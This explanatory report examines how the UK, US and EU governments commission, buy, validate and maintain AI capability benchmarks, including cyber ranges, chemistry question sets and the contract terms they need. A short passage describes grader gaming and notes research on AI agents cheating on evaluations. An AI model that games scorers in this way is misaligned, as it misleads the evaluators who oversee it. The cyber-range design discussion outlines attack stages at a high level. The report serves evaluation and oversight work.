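# Government-commissioned AI benchmarks built by outside researchers: how they are obtained, checked, maintained and used

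## Who commissions AI benchmarks, and what can go wrong with them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring method. Testers give the items to an AI model and use its scores to measure a capability, such as skill at chemistry or at breaking into computers, or a behaviour, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Companies and universities have long published benchmarks to compare models. Since 2023 governments have also used them to find out whether the most capable models, known as frontier models, could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon.

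Government testers get some of their benchmarks from contractors, non-profits and university groups, and take over others that researchers have already published. They do this because few public bodies employ enough specialists in every field that worries them. An item on chemical synthesis, for example, needs a chemist to write it and preferably another to check it. Here, the commissioner is the government body that obtains a benchmark, the builder is the outside party that makes it, and the maintainer is whoever keeps it working afterwards. These may be three separate organisations, so one may find a fault that another is responsible for fixing.

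### The government bodies

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which staff wrote before the name change, its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The institute tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affect people and society, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are.

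AISI uses benchmarks early in its process because they are quick. In the scheme it described, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and a worrying or surprising result triggers slower work by human experts. AISI also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and considered the science too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe.

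The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title. The new name fits a recent executive order that requires executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. Most of the center's benchmark work appeared under the name CAISI.

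NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models. The most direct instruction on benchmarks comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which NIST (2026) quoted in a March briefing: "Build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". An agency that obtained a benchmark and then let it decay would not have followed this instruction. To carry it out, CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose other members are the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency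 and the National Institutes of Health.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 the center had no permanent head. The Associated Press also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. That seems right for reports on how particular models perform but too broad for everything else, since in October the center and two security agencies issued guidance on handling incidents in AI training and testing. A further claim, that officials now report informally to a White House office, rests on two unnamed former officials.

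The European Commission's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has legal powers over the models' developers. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, already requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound within the test itself), external validity and reproducibility. The worked example below explains the last two terms.

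All three belong, directly or through their governments, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since narrowed its focus to the science of testing. The network's *Best Practice* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

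### One item and its possible faults

Suppose a commissioner wants to know how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications without human help. That skill is the construct, which is the capability or behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure.

To make one item, the builder sets up a small web server with a deliberate weakness in its login page and places a file on it that holds a random string, the flag. The task is a short text with the server's address and an instruction to find the flag. Security trainers call this format a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), and the AI Security Institute uses it extensively. A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester wraps it in a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent. The scaffold supplies a prompt and tools (here, a command line), runs each command the model writes, and feeds the output back until the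 model submits an answer or runs out of steps. The scorer, a few lines of code, compares the answer with the flag and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the model succeeds in six of ten attempts, its score on the item is 0.6. A simple benchmark score is the average of its item scores.

Many items are open questions, which can't be scored by matching the answer to a fixed string. For these, AISI uses a second language model, called an autograder, to mark each answer against a rubric written by domain experts. Human experts also mark some of the answers, and AISI calibrates the autograder against their marks.

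Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. The web item loses construct validity if the builder leaves the flag file where anyone can download it, because a model can then score 1 without attacking the login page. Earning a high mark through a gap in the scorer, without doing the intended task, is called grader gaming. CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on evaluations. A scorer that checks only the outcome can also miss honest mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake on the way. Only the transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, would reveal that mistake.

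Scores can also come out too low. A model that could exploit the weakness may refuse the request, or run out of steps because a tool is hard to use. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do. But elicitation can inflate a score if testers tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

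External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real conditions. Our web server has no defenders watching it, and we state in the prompt that there is something to find. A real attacker has no such assurance and may need to cross many machines. An item can therefore measure its construct well but poorly predict what would happen in an attack on a company.

A benchmark result is reproducible if another team that runs the same benchmark on the same model gets the same result within the stated uncertainty. If a model succeeds in six of ten attempts, its score of 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction, so a second team's score of 0.4 does not contradict it. If the model fails all ten of the second team's attempts, the two teams probably ran different tests in practice, perhaps with different limits on the number of steps.

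Contamination means that the model has been exposed to the items or their answers, in training or during the test, so its score overstates its ability. A public online walkthrough would contaminate the web item if the model trained on it or found it through a scaffold that allows web searches. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose items nobody publishes.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new model captures every flag, a buyer can't use the benchmark to rank products. The problem is worse for a government, because a perfect score shows that a model can do at least this much but not how much more it could do.

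DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI released in October 2026, shows how hard it is to avoid all of these faults at once. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly and that the best reached about 67%. The benchmark is therefore well short of saturation, and Scale withholds the questions. Its construct validity is less certain. Scale's research lead said that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A model's accuracy on questions is only a proxy for that. AISI measures uplift in separate studies, which compare people with AI assistance to people with existing tools such as internet search.

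### Four relations between a government and an outside benchmark

Who must deal with such faults depends on how the government body obtained the benchmark. The table shows the typical division of roles under the four common arrangements, though a particular agreement can differ.

| Relation | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned: built at the government's request | Builder or government, depending on the contract | Government, often the builder too | Builder while the agreement lasts, then whoever the commissioner pays |
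| Bought or licensed: already built, not public | Usually the builder | Government, within the licence | Builder, or the government where the terms allow changes |
| Adopted: taken from public research | Original researchers, usually under an open licence | Anyone | Original researchers if they still have time, otherwise each user |
| Hosted: run for a data owner | Data owner | Government host | Data owner for the items, host for the software |

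DualChem is the closest to a commission because the government chose the field and Scale built the questions, although it came out of a research and development agreement rather than an ordinary purchase. Scale has also run about 30 frontier models on it, so the government is not the only party with results. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Network's guidance also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination.

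A wider set of CAISI agreements provides for access to existing private benchmarks and for sharing versions that CAISI has improved. In its March briefing, NIST named among the partners METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that test AI models, along with Scale AI, the research organisation RAND and several universities. Sharing improved versions matters for upkeep because if a user finds a wrong answer but may not pass on the correction, every other user is left with the error.

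Adopting an existing public benchmark is the cheapest way to start. Inspect, the open-source testing software AISI created, comes with many of them, as does Moonshot, another testing tool. But no contract obliges the original researchers to answer bug reports years later, and if a government fixes its own copy, its scores may no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

Hosting suits an owner of valuable data who does not want to publish it. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Under the road map (NIST 2026), a data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs and scores the models, then publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events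 in video, and with results from a single model. It aims to have hundreds of tests. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material, and cautions that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data. The road map contains no rule on who corrects a faulty answer key, so the last row of the table is inferred from the data owner's understanding of the items and NIST's control of the software.

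A looser arrangement would leave the data with their owner. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working on data without the owner handing them over. NIST expects the collaboration to meet the security needs of both developers and data owners.

The government may hire a company to supply the computers even when it runs a benchmark itself. Hansen, in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, described a February 2026 notice in which NIST sought companies to host open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for CAISI's evaluations. NIST wanted hosts that do not retain the data from those runs. This is essential for a held-out benchmark, because a host that kept its logs would have a copy of the questions.

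### The official guidance

On 30 January 2026 NIST released a first draft of its guide to automated benchmarks, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes a voluntary document for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether as developers, deployers or third-party testers. The draft has a glossary and three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version yet. Its AI news listing in mid-November 2026 included none, and the Network's July document still links to the January draft.

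The Network's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, grew out of a shared effort. CAISI hosted Network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and in February NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. The *Best Practice* is non-binding guidance that builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds more specific advice for third-party evaluators, for example on elicitation.

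The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited the document to existing automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It excluded how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, both of which a commissioner badly needs to know. It also left out adversarial testing of safeguards, studies of human uplift, and agentic evaluations, though it noted that many of the document's practices apply to agentic evaluations. The web item above is agentic, so a government body that orders a set of such items will find no advice from the Network on writing the specification, only partial advice on running the test, and none on interpreting the score.

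The Network advises evaluators to write down what a benchmark claims to measure, to inspect items by hand where they can, and to validate automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It wrote this advice for people choosing among finished benchmarks, but a commissioner could put the same checks into a contract as conditions of acceptance. The Network also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily mark, at the expense of the ones they care about. A commissioner faces this pressure before the builder writes any items.

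The nearest official text on building a benchmark is another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), published in August with a comment period to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft gives a four-stage method, with a worked example, that an organisation can use to develop an assessment suited to its own objectives. The method covers AI systems of every kind, from statistical models to agents. It assumes that the organisation designs the assessment itself, for its own use, so a government body that buys from an outside builder has to decide for itself how to divide the work.

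## Obtaining a benchmark: bounties, contracts, tenders and adoption

How a government body obtains a benchmark largely determines this division of work. It can offer a reward for finished tasks, hire one firm, invite bids for a large programme, or take over an existing test. AISI has tried most of these methods. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), publishes notices of the contracts it awards, so the British purchases are the easiest to study.

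### A bounty for single tasks

In November 2024 AISI invited individuals and organisations to build tasks that test whether a model can act on its own, for example by copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds. Applicants first sent in a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Applicants whose task designs passed received £2,000 for computing and built the tasks in a second stage, with feedback from AISI. Interest was higher than AISI had expected, so it moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025.

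AISI expected to pay £100–200 per development hour, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional ones. These figures imply 15 to 150 hours of work per task, or 30 to 75 if the smallest reward is paid at the lowest rate and the largest at the highest. A suite of 50 tasks would cost £150,000–750,000 in rewards. If a different applicant builds each task, the £2,000 computing awards would add £100,000. AISI would also lose £2,000 on every applicant who reaches the second stage and then fails, and its staff would have to read all the designs, including the many that don't lead to a successful task.

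Apart from that £2,000, the builder bears the risk, because AISI pays the reward only for work that meets its criteria. A specialist with an even chance of success should therefore expect £50–100 an hour, and someone with well-paid security work on offer might reasonably decline. The arrangement lets AISI hear from people it would not have thought to hire, and drop a weak design before anyone has spent weeks on it. The drawback of having many builders is that each knows at least one item. The bounty page also mentions no duty to repair a task after payment.

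It is unclear what the bounty produced, because AISI does not seem to have published the number of tasks it accepted or the total it paid. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised a related research sprint in London, with £3,400 in prizes for participants who designed tasks, and 49 people signed up. But a sprint produces ideas and rough prototypes, and AISI was paying for finished tasks.

DSIT hired a small company, Smarter Society, under a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for external evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The award notice does not mention the bounty, but the dates fit, as does the stated aim to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". If the whole sum had gone on rewards at the advertised rates, it would have paid for between about 150 and 770 tasks. But DSIT did not separate rewards from the company's fee, so outsiders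 cannot work out the cost of an accepted task.

### Contracts for larger pieces of work

One person can build a bounty task in a few weeks, but a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt a multi-step attack, needs a team. In January 2025, DSIT awarded a £999,600 contract for ranges that resemble a company's network (DSIT, 2025). The notice lists the supplier as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle. This is almost certainly the security company SpecterOps, whose product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes AISI's thanks for designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks.

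DSIT set out what the supplier had to deliver:

- a specification for the range, compatible with AISI's software Inspect, and specifications for the tasks in it
- a solver for each task, meaning a working solution that proves the task is possible
- an automated grader that gives details of how far the model got
- human baselines, meaning the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and an estimate of the expertise each task requires.

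The supplier did not have to build an agent, but it had to keep the task details secret by not testing the tasks on any model with logging. These requirements are good because, for example, AISI could not tell a weak model from a broken range without a solver. DSIT (2025) used almost the same wording a few weeks earlier, when it paid Hack The Box, a security training company, £590,500 for ranges that imitate critical national infrastructure.

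The SpecterOps purchase probably involved some competition, although it may look like a direct contract with a chosen firm. DSIT bought through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of pre-qualified suppliers from which a department can buy directly or after a short contest. The notice gives a closing date of 20 December 2024, which would make little sense without bids. In January 2024, DSIT made an undisputed direct award to FutureHouse, an organisation in San Francisco, paying £235,084 under an eight-week contract for biology evaluations in which the model can use tools (DSIT, 2024). A direct award is fast and suits a field with one obvious expert, but the buyer has no rival bid to compare the price with.

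The price of the SpecterOps ranges is still hard to judge, because the notice does not give the number of ranges or tasks. The same money would have bought 66 tasks at the bounty's highest normal price, although a single range can take far more work than a bounty task. At £200 an hour, it would have bought about 5,000 hours of work, enough to occupy about 18 people full time for the seven weeks of the contract, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. SpecterOps seems more likely to have charged a higher rate, started early, or adapted ranges it already had. If it adapted existing ranges, AISI needs to know which parts other customers also have.

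DSIT has used different criteria to choose between bids. For a £400,000 suite of automated benchmarks on chemistry and biology, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute: LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024) lists price as the only award criterion. Four firms bid and Deloitte, a consultancy, won. If the notice is complete, this was a poor way to buy test items, because cheap questions are much easier to write than good ones. A year later, Rethink Priorities UK beat 17 rivals to become AISI's research partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities, under a contract worth up to £5 million. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) weights quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. Under these weights, a bid that scores 90 for quality and 50 for price beats one that scores 70 for quality and 100 for price, provided their social value scores are equal.

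AISI has also bought a team's time without specifying the product in advance. It hired Pattern Labs, a security firm, for almost £460,000 over six months from September 2024 to devise attacks on frontier models, protections against them, and sets of harmful requests that models should refuse. According to the contract text that PublicTechnology reported, the firm would spend the first month scoping the work with AISI's researchers. After that, it had to deliver "a steady stream of relevant output" and meet an AISI researcher once a week. AISI could redirect the work whenever a new model or attack appeared, and the contract could be extended by three months. Such a loose requirement gives the buyer little basis for complaint if the output disappoints.

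None of these purchases met the need permanently. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* sought a supplier to help "deploy and expand" AISI's existing automated benchmarks and to support its studies of human uplift. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* estimated a further project in the same field at £950,000. Commissioners will probably need to budget for more work after the first delivery.

### The European Commission's tender

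The European AI Office went to the market once, for everything. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the value of the tender, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, as €9.08 million in six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, roughly the harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI
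6. software, cloud support and methods for testing models on agentic benchmarks.

An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. That is less than AISI paid Hack The Box for six months. The real split may be quite different.

The European Commission's tender text, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for each of the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model (an account of how the harm could occur), scenarios, and thresholds. It then develops new evaluation tools private to the Commission and fits existing public evaluations into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, briefs the AI Office on new models and incidents, and carries out more complex work on demand, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in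 which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The amount of each task varies by lot.

AISI already knew what it wanted when it ordered its ranges, whereas the Commission is also paying for help deciding what to measure. This is sensible for an office that needs to cover five very different risks, but it means that the same contractor may propose a threshold, build the test for it, and then measure a model against it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. A developer facing such a request would have good reason to examine who set the threshold, so the AI Office should keep a record showing that its own officials set it.

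FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead a three-year project for the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors provide expertise in threat modelling (GovAI), CBRN threats (Nemesys Insights) and engineering evaluations (Equistamp). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the harmful manipulation lot.

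The sociotechnical work went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford as partners. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

These names come from the winners' own announcements, not an official award notice, which would normally also give each lot's value and the number of bids. The winners of the cyber, loss-of-control and software lots and the lead contractor for harmful manipulation remain unconfirmed.

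A tender this large takes time. The Commission wrote the text before August 2025, so at least five months passed before Technopolis started. AISI's bounty went from launch to final deadline in about four months. Builders of agentic tasks also need to know early what software will run the tasks, but the Commission was buying that software in the same tender. AISI avoided this problem because it had already written Inspect and could require every builder to use it.

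### Adopting a test that already exists

In the Commission's tender, adopting existing tests is paid work. SecureBio (2026) plans to integrate established tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and to develop custom evaluations where those tests leave gaps. This order of work makes sense because the AI Office gets tests it can run early in the project, and the expensive new items go where no adequate test exists.

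However, an existing test was built for someone else's purpose, and a contractor that owns one has an incentive to conclude that it fits. SecureBio will also carry out quality assurance and human baselining, but a different member of the consortium, or the AI Office, should decide whether SecureBio's own test covers the Commission's scenarios. If volunteers maintain the adopted test as public code, the adopter may also have to help pay for its upkeep.

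SecureBio called the European work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from CAISI. It gave no date, amount or description for the American award, so we can't tell whether the US and the EU are paying for different items or for some of the same ones. Shared items would let the two governments compare their results directly, but a single leak would spoil the test for both.

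### Terms the contract needs

The commissioner needs much the same promises from the builder whichever route it takes. The table compares these promises with what the public documents show. A term missing from a notice may still be in the contract. For example, a notice for non-public capture-the-flag scenarios, which the procurement site Stotles copied as *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, refers to a folder of redacted contract documents.

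| Term | What goes wrong without it | What the public documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or licence | The commissioner can't change or share items it paid for | AISI put the bounty's terms in a separate document; the notices for the ranges contain none |
| Secrecy of items | Items end up in training data | DSIT barred testing on models with logging; the European Commission wanted its new tools to be private |
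| Reference solutions | An impossible task looks like a weak model | DSIT and DSIT required one for every range task |
| Acceptance criteria | The commissioner pays for faulty items | AISI paid full bounties only for work that met its criteria; the range notices contain no pass marks |
| Duty to repair | Known errors stay in the benchmark | None in the range notices or on the bounty page |
| Limits on resale | A developer buys the government's test and trains on it | None in the range notices or on the bounty page |
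| Disclosure of other clients | The commissioner can't judge a conflict of interest | None in the range notices or on the bounty page |

The government doesn't need to own the items if its licence lets it correct them, keep using them after the contract ends, and share them with another team that wants to reproduce a result. A builder will charge more to give up all rights. The right to share matters to members of the International Network, because if a British licence covers only AISI, the Canadian institute can't check AISI's figures on the same test.

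Secrecy has to bind people as well as companies, because everyone who helps write a tool knows what is in it, even if the tool is private to the Commission. The CBRN consortium alone includes six organisations. The contract should therefore cover subcontractors and staff who leave, and name the people who have seen the answers. The ban on models with logging is a useful start, but it would not stop a builder's employee from reusing a task in a later job.

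The contract should set acceptance criteria as well as list deliverables. If it asks only for a human baseline, a builder could comply by timing one colleague for an afternoon. It should state how many people must attempt each task, what skills they need, and what share of tasks they must solve before the commissioner pays. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, set minimum requirements of this general kind for submissions to AISI's bounty and made the use of Inspect compulsory.

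A buyer in a hurry is most likely to forget to include terms for repair. The SpecterOps contract ended on 30 April 2025, and the published notice does not specify who would fix a broken machine in the range after that. The standard forms allow for some protection. An order form on Contracts Finder, the British register of public contracts, has fields for a guarantee and for service credits, which are price reductions for poor service, but both are marked "N/A". The form comes from RM6200, the purchasing system through which AISI hired Deloitte and Rethink Priorities, though the buyer in this case may be another body. A commissioner could instead hold back a tenth of the price for a year, or buy a fixed number of repair days in advance. Buying repair days is fairer to a small builder, who may not be able to wait a year for full payment.

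A permanent ban on resale would be too broad. Builders work from general knowledge, such as how attackers move between machines, and no firm would give up the right to use it again. A narrower clause could keep the exact networks, tasks and solutions exclusive to the government for as long as it uses them, and leave the builder free to make new ones for others. It is difficult to decide when a new range is too similar to the old one, so the commissioner and builder should agree on a rule before signing, perhaps that no two ranges may share the same complete path of attack.

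### Builders who also work for developers

These clauses matter because governments and AI companies seek out the same specialists. SpecterOps offers its ranges to government agencies that want to know whether a model threatens national security, and to AI companies that want to evaluate their models and deploy them safely. While AISI was paying Pattern Labs to attack models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the firm stated on its website, as PublicTechnology reported, "We enable labs to push the frontier of technology". The site did not name those labs. The public documents do not show whether either firm gave AISI a list of its clients.

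Governments have good reasons to hire such firms anyway. SpecterOps bases its scenarios on attacks that its staff have carried out in clients' real networks, and few people who don't do this work could build a convincing substitute. A builder that also works with developers sees how current agents behave, and so learns which tasks they can cheat on or fail for trivial reasons. That work may also keep its specialists employed between government contracts. If governments hired only firms with no developer clients, they would get more independence but probably worse tests.

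One objection is that a firm which depends on developers for its income may avoid embarrassing them. SpecterOps describes its ranges as a neutral proving ground, with no bias towards any model architecture or vendor. That addresses the concern that it might favour one developer over another, but not that it might make its ranges too easy for all of them. Its commercial interest could also lead it to make them too hard. In a 2026 datasheet, SpecterOps advertised large networks as an environment "where AI limitations become measurable", which gives it a reason to build ranges that models fail. AISI needs some tasks that models can already do, or it will detect progress only late.

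The other part is leakage, which I worry about more through routine sales than through bad faith. SpecterOps sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, which it calls its "greatest hits" of attack techniques. If AISI's ranges share much with that catalogue, a developer could buy something close to the government's test, use it in training, and get a higher score without knowing why. The published notice does not show whether the catalogue and AISI's ranges overlap.

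Leakage looks like a bigger danger than bias for AISI's ranges, because AISI runs the tests in its own software and reads the results itself, so the builder has little influence over a score after handing over the range. Bias matters more in the European CBRN lot, where FAR.AI's consortium will assess frontier models as well as build the benchmarks. These documents contain no evidence that a client relationship has changed a test or a result, but they include so little information about clients that an outsider probably wouldn't notice if one had.

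The easiest remedy is for the builder to disclose its client list to the commissioner in confidence before the award and update it during the contract. The commissioner can then ask that the people who write items for the government benchmark not also prepare training material for a developer. Having a body such as NIST host the benchmark closes one route for leaks, but the builder still knows the items.

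A second builder also helps, and AISI has ranges from both SpecterOps and Hack The Box, with solvers and human baselines for each. If a new model improved sharply on one firm's ranges but hardly at all on the other's, even on tasks that people find equally hard, AISI would have good reason to ask which firm the developer had been buying from. The cause might also be a real difference between company networks and infrastructure.

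## Deciding what the benchmark should measure

Two firms' ranges are only comparable if both firms built them to measure the same thing, so the commissioner has to decide what to measure before ordering either one. A mistake in this decision is also the hardest to undo, because a builder can correct a wrong answer after delivery but can't turn a test of one skill into a test of another.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing, define the construct, and then consider whether the test measures it. A commissioner ordering a new test must also turn an outcome it fears into a list of tasks and a sentence explaining what the score will mean.

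### From a feared outcome to a list of tasks

Suppose a government worries that a criminal group with little technical skill will use an AI model to steal customer records from a mid-sized company. In the government's risk model, the group gets into one employee's computer, explores the network, takes over accounts with more access, reaches the customer database, copies the records to a machine it controls, and demands money. The risk model should also describe the attacker, because an amateur may fail at a step that a professional could complete in an hour.

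Next, the commissioner looks for the step that limits the attacker. Say the group gets into an office computer in 90% of its attempts, gets from there to the database in 10% of those cases, and copies the records out in 80% of the cases where it reaches the database. It succeeds overall in 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 7%, of attempts. A model that made the break-in certain would raise this to 8%, while one that raised the success rate of the middle step to 50% would raise it to 36%, so the middle step is the one to test. However, this calculation doesn't include the number of attempts. If the model made break-ins take so little effort that the group could try a hundred companies instead of ten, thefts would rise tenfold even if the success rate of the middle step stayed the same.

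A real commissioner will rarely have such figures and will have to rely on incident reports and specialists' judgement. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that AISI's ranges give the model access to the network at the start because attackers have many ways to get that far. He also said that AISI's cyber team now ran fewer studies of targeted phishing because, although it still considered phishing a real risk, it thought existing evidence covered it well enough. A commissioner can therefore leave a step out because it doesn't hold attackers back or because another test of it would teach the commissioner little.

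The construct follows from the chosen step. In our example, it could be the ability to start from an ordinary employee's account, reach a named database on a company network, and copy records out without human help or setting off an alarm. The commissioner should write down what the construct leaves out, such as tricking employees or attacking factory equipment, so that nobody assumes the score covers it. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of a construct separately. A model might explore networks well but be very poor at avoiding detection.

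To turn the construct into tasks, the commissioner lists the ways in which real company networks differ and picks combinations. Two sizes of network, three mixes of operating systems, and monitoring switched on or off make 12 combinations, so two networks of each kind would make 24 items. Ranges are expensive, and the commissioner may only be able to afford six. It could then build one small network for each of the six combinations of operating systems and monitoring, and accept that the benchmark won't measure how models perform on large networks. A few short items on single skills, such as finding a reused password, would help explain why a model fails the longer items.

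The scorer should check for the outcome described in the risk model. A program can check whether the records arrived on the outside machine, count the stages the model completed, and read the alerts from the monitoring software. The commissioner should keep these results separate, because if they are combined into a single score, a model that steals the records but triggers alerts could score the same as one that gets halfway without triggering any.

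The commissioning body also has to decide how to treat repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 89% is the relevant figure if the attacker can retry without consequence. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the 20% is closer to the attacker's real chance of success, and reliability matters most. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on the draft of NIST AI 800-2, called accuracy necessary but insufficient and asked for reliability to become a separate evaluation objective.

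Last, the commissioner should draft the claim that the benchmark is meant to support, before anyone builds anything. It might read: "Starting from an employee's account, this model copied records out of small, monitored networks in 20% of attempts, with these tools and this limit on steps." A minister would probably rather know whether the model lets amateurs rob companies. The benchmark can't show that on its own, because it doesn't test amateurs or any real company's defences.

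### How much evidence a claim needs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, explain this problem with an example from mathematics. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim needs much more evidence because it is much further from what the test measured. On their view, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A government that adopts someone else's test may therefore be able to use it to support a narrow claim, even if it fails to support a broad one.

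The distance also depends on how the benchmark relates to the risk. The Network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome.

A range that copies a company network measures our example construct directly. The evidence for it mostly has to show that the items span the relevant kinds of network and that the format resembles real use. Direct measurement is usually the most expensive choice, and even a good copy leaves out some features of a real network.

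A set of questions about network security can test whether a model knows how attacks work. The questions are cheap and quick to run, but a model may have this knowledge and still fail to carry out an attack. The commissioner therefore needs specialists and a risk model to establish why the knowledge matters to an attacker. It should also check that models with higher scores on the questions do better at attacking a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practice and testing.

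The evidence that a test predicts an outcome is a record of correct predictions. Such a record is hard to get for the outcomes governments fear most, since serious attacks are rare and victims may keep them quiet. A commissioner could set a more modest target and use short tasks to predict how models will perform on an expensive cyber range. It would need to set the prediction rule using results from some models and check it on others. If the predictions were accurate, it could reserve the range for models that did well on the short tasks.

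### Why AISI moved from CTFs to ranges

When AISI's cyber team designed its first tests in 2023, many evaluations consisted of graded questions and answers. The team went straight to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) instead, Ghanem said, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before release and needed tests that it could run and score automatically.

AISI commissioned its own CTFs before it adapted public ones, because it thought it knew better than the organisers of public challenges which risks it wanted to model. But public challenges turned out to provide a human baseline, since hundreds of people may have already attempted one, and this baseline includes the time the first solver took. The drawback is that players post their solutions online. A commissioned CTF can stay private, but then AISI has to find people to attempt it.

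A CTF also gives only a pass or a fail. A tester can add checkpoints or use automatic graders to read the logs and find where agents get stuck. Ghanem found the graders useful for hundreds or thousands of runs. But better scoring could not make up for what the tasks left out. The table compares the CTFs he described with what AISI wanted from a range.

| Feature | Typical CTF | What AISI wanted from a range |
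|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | Linux servers | Several, including Windows |
| Network layout | A few machines that can all see each other | Machines behind firewalls, which the agent has to discover |
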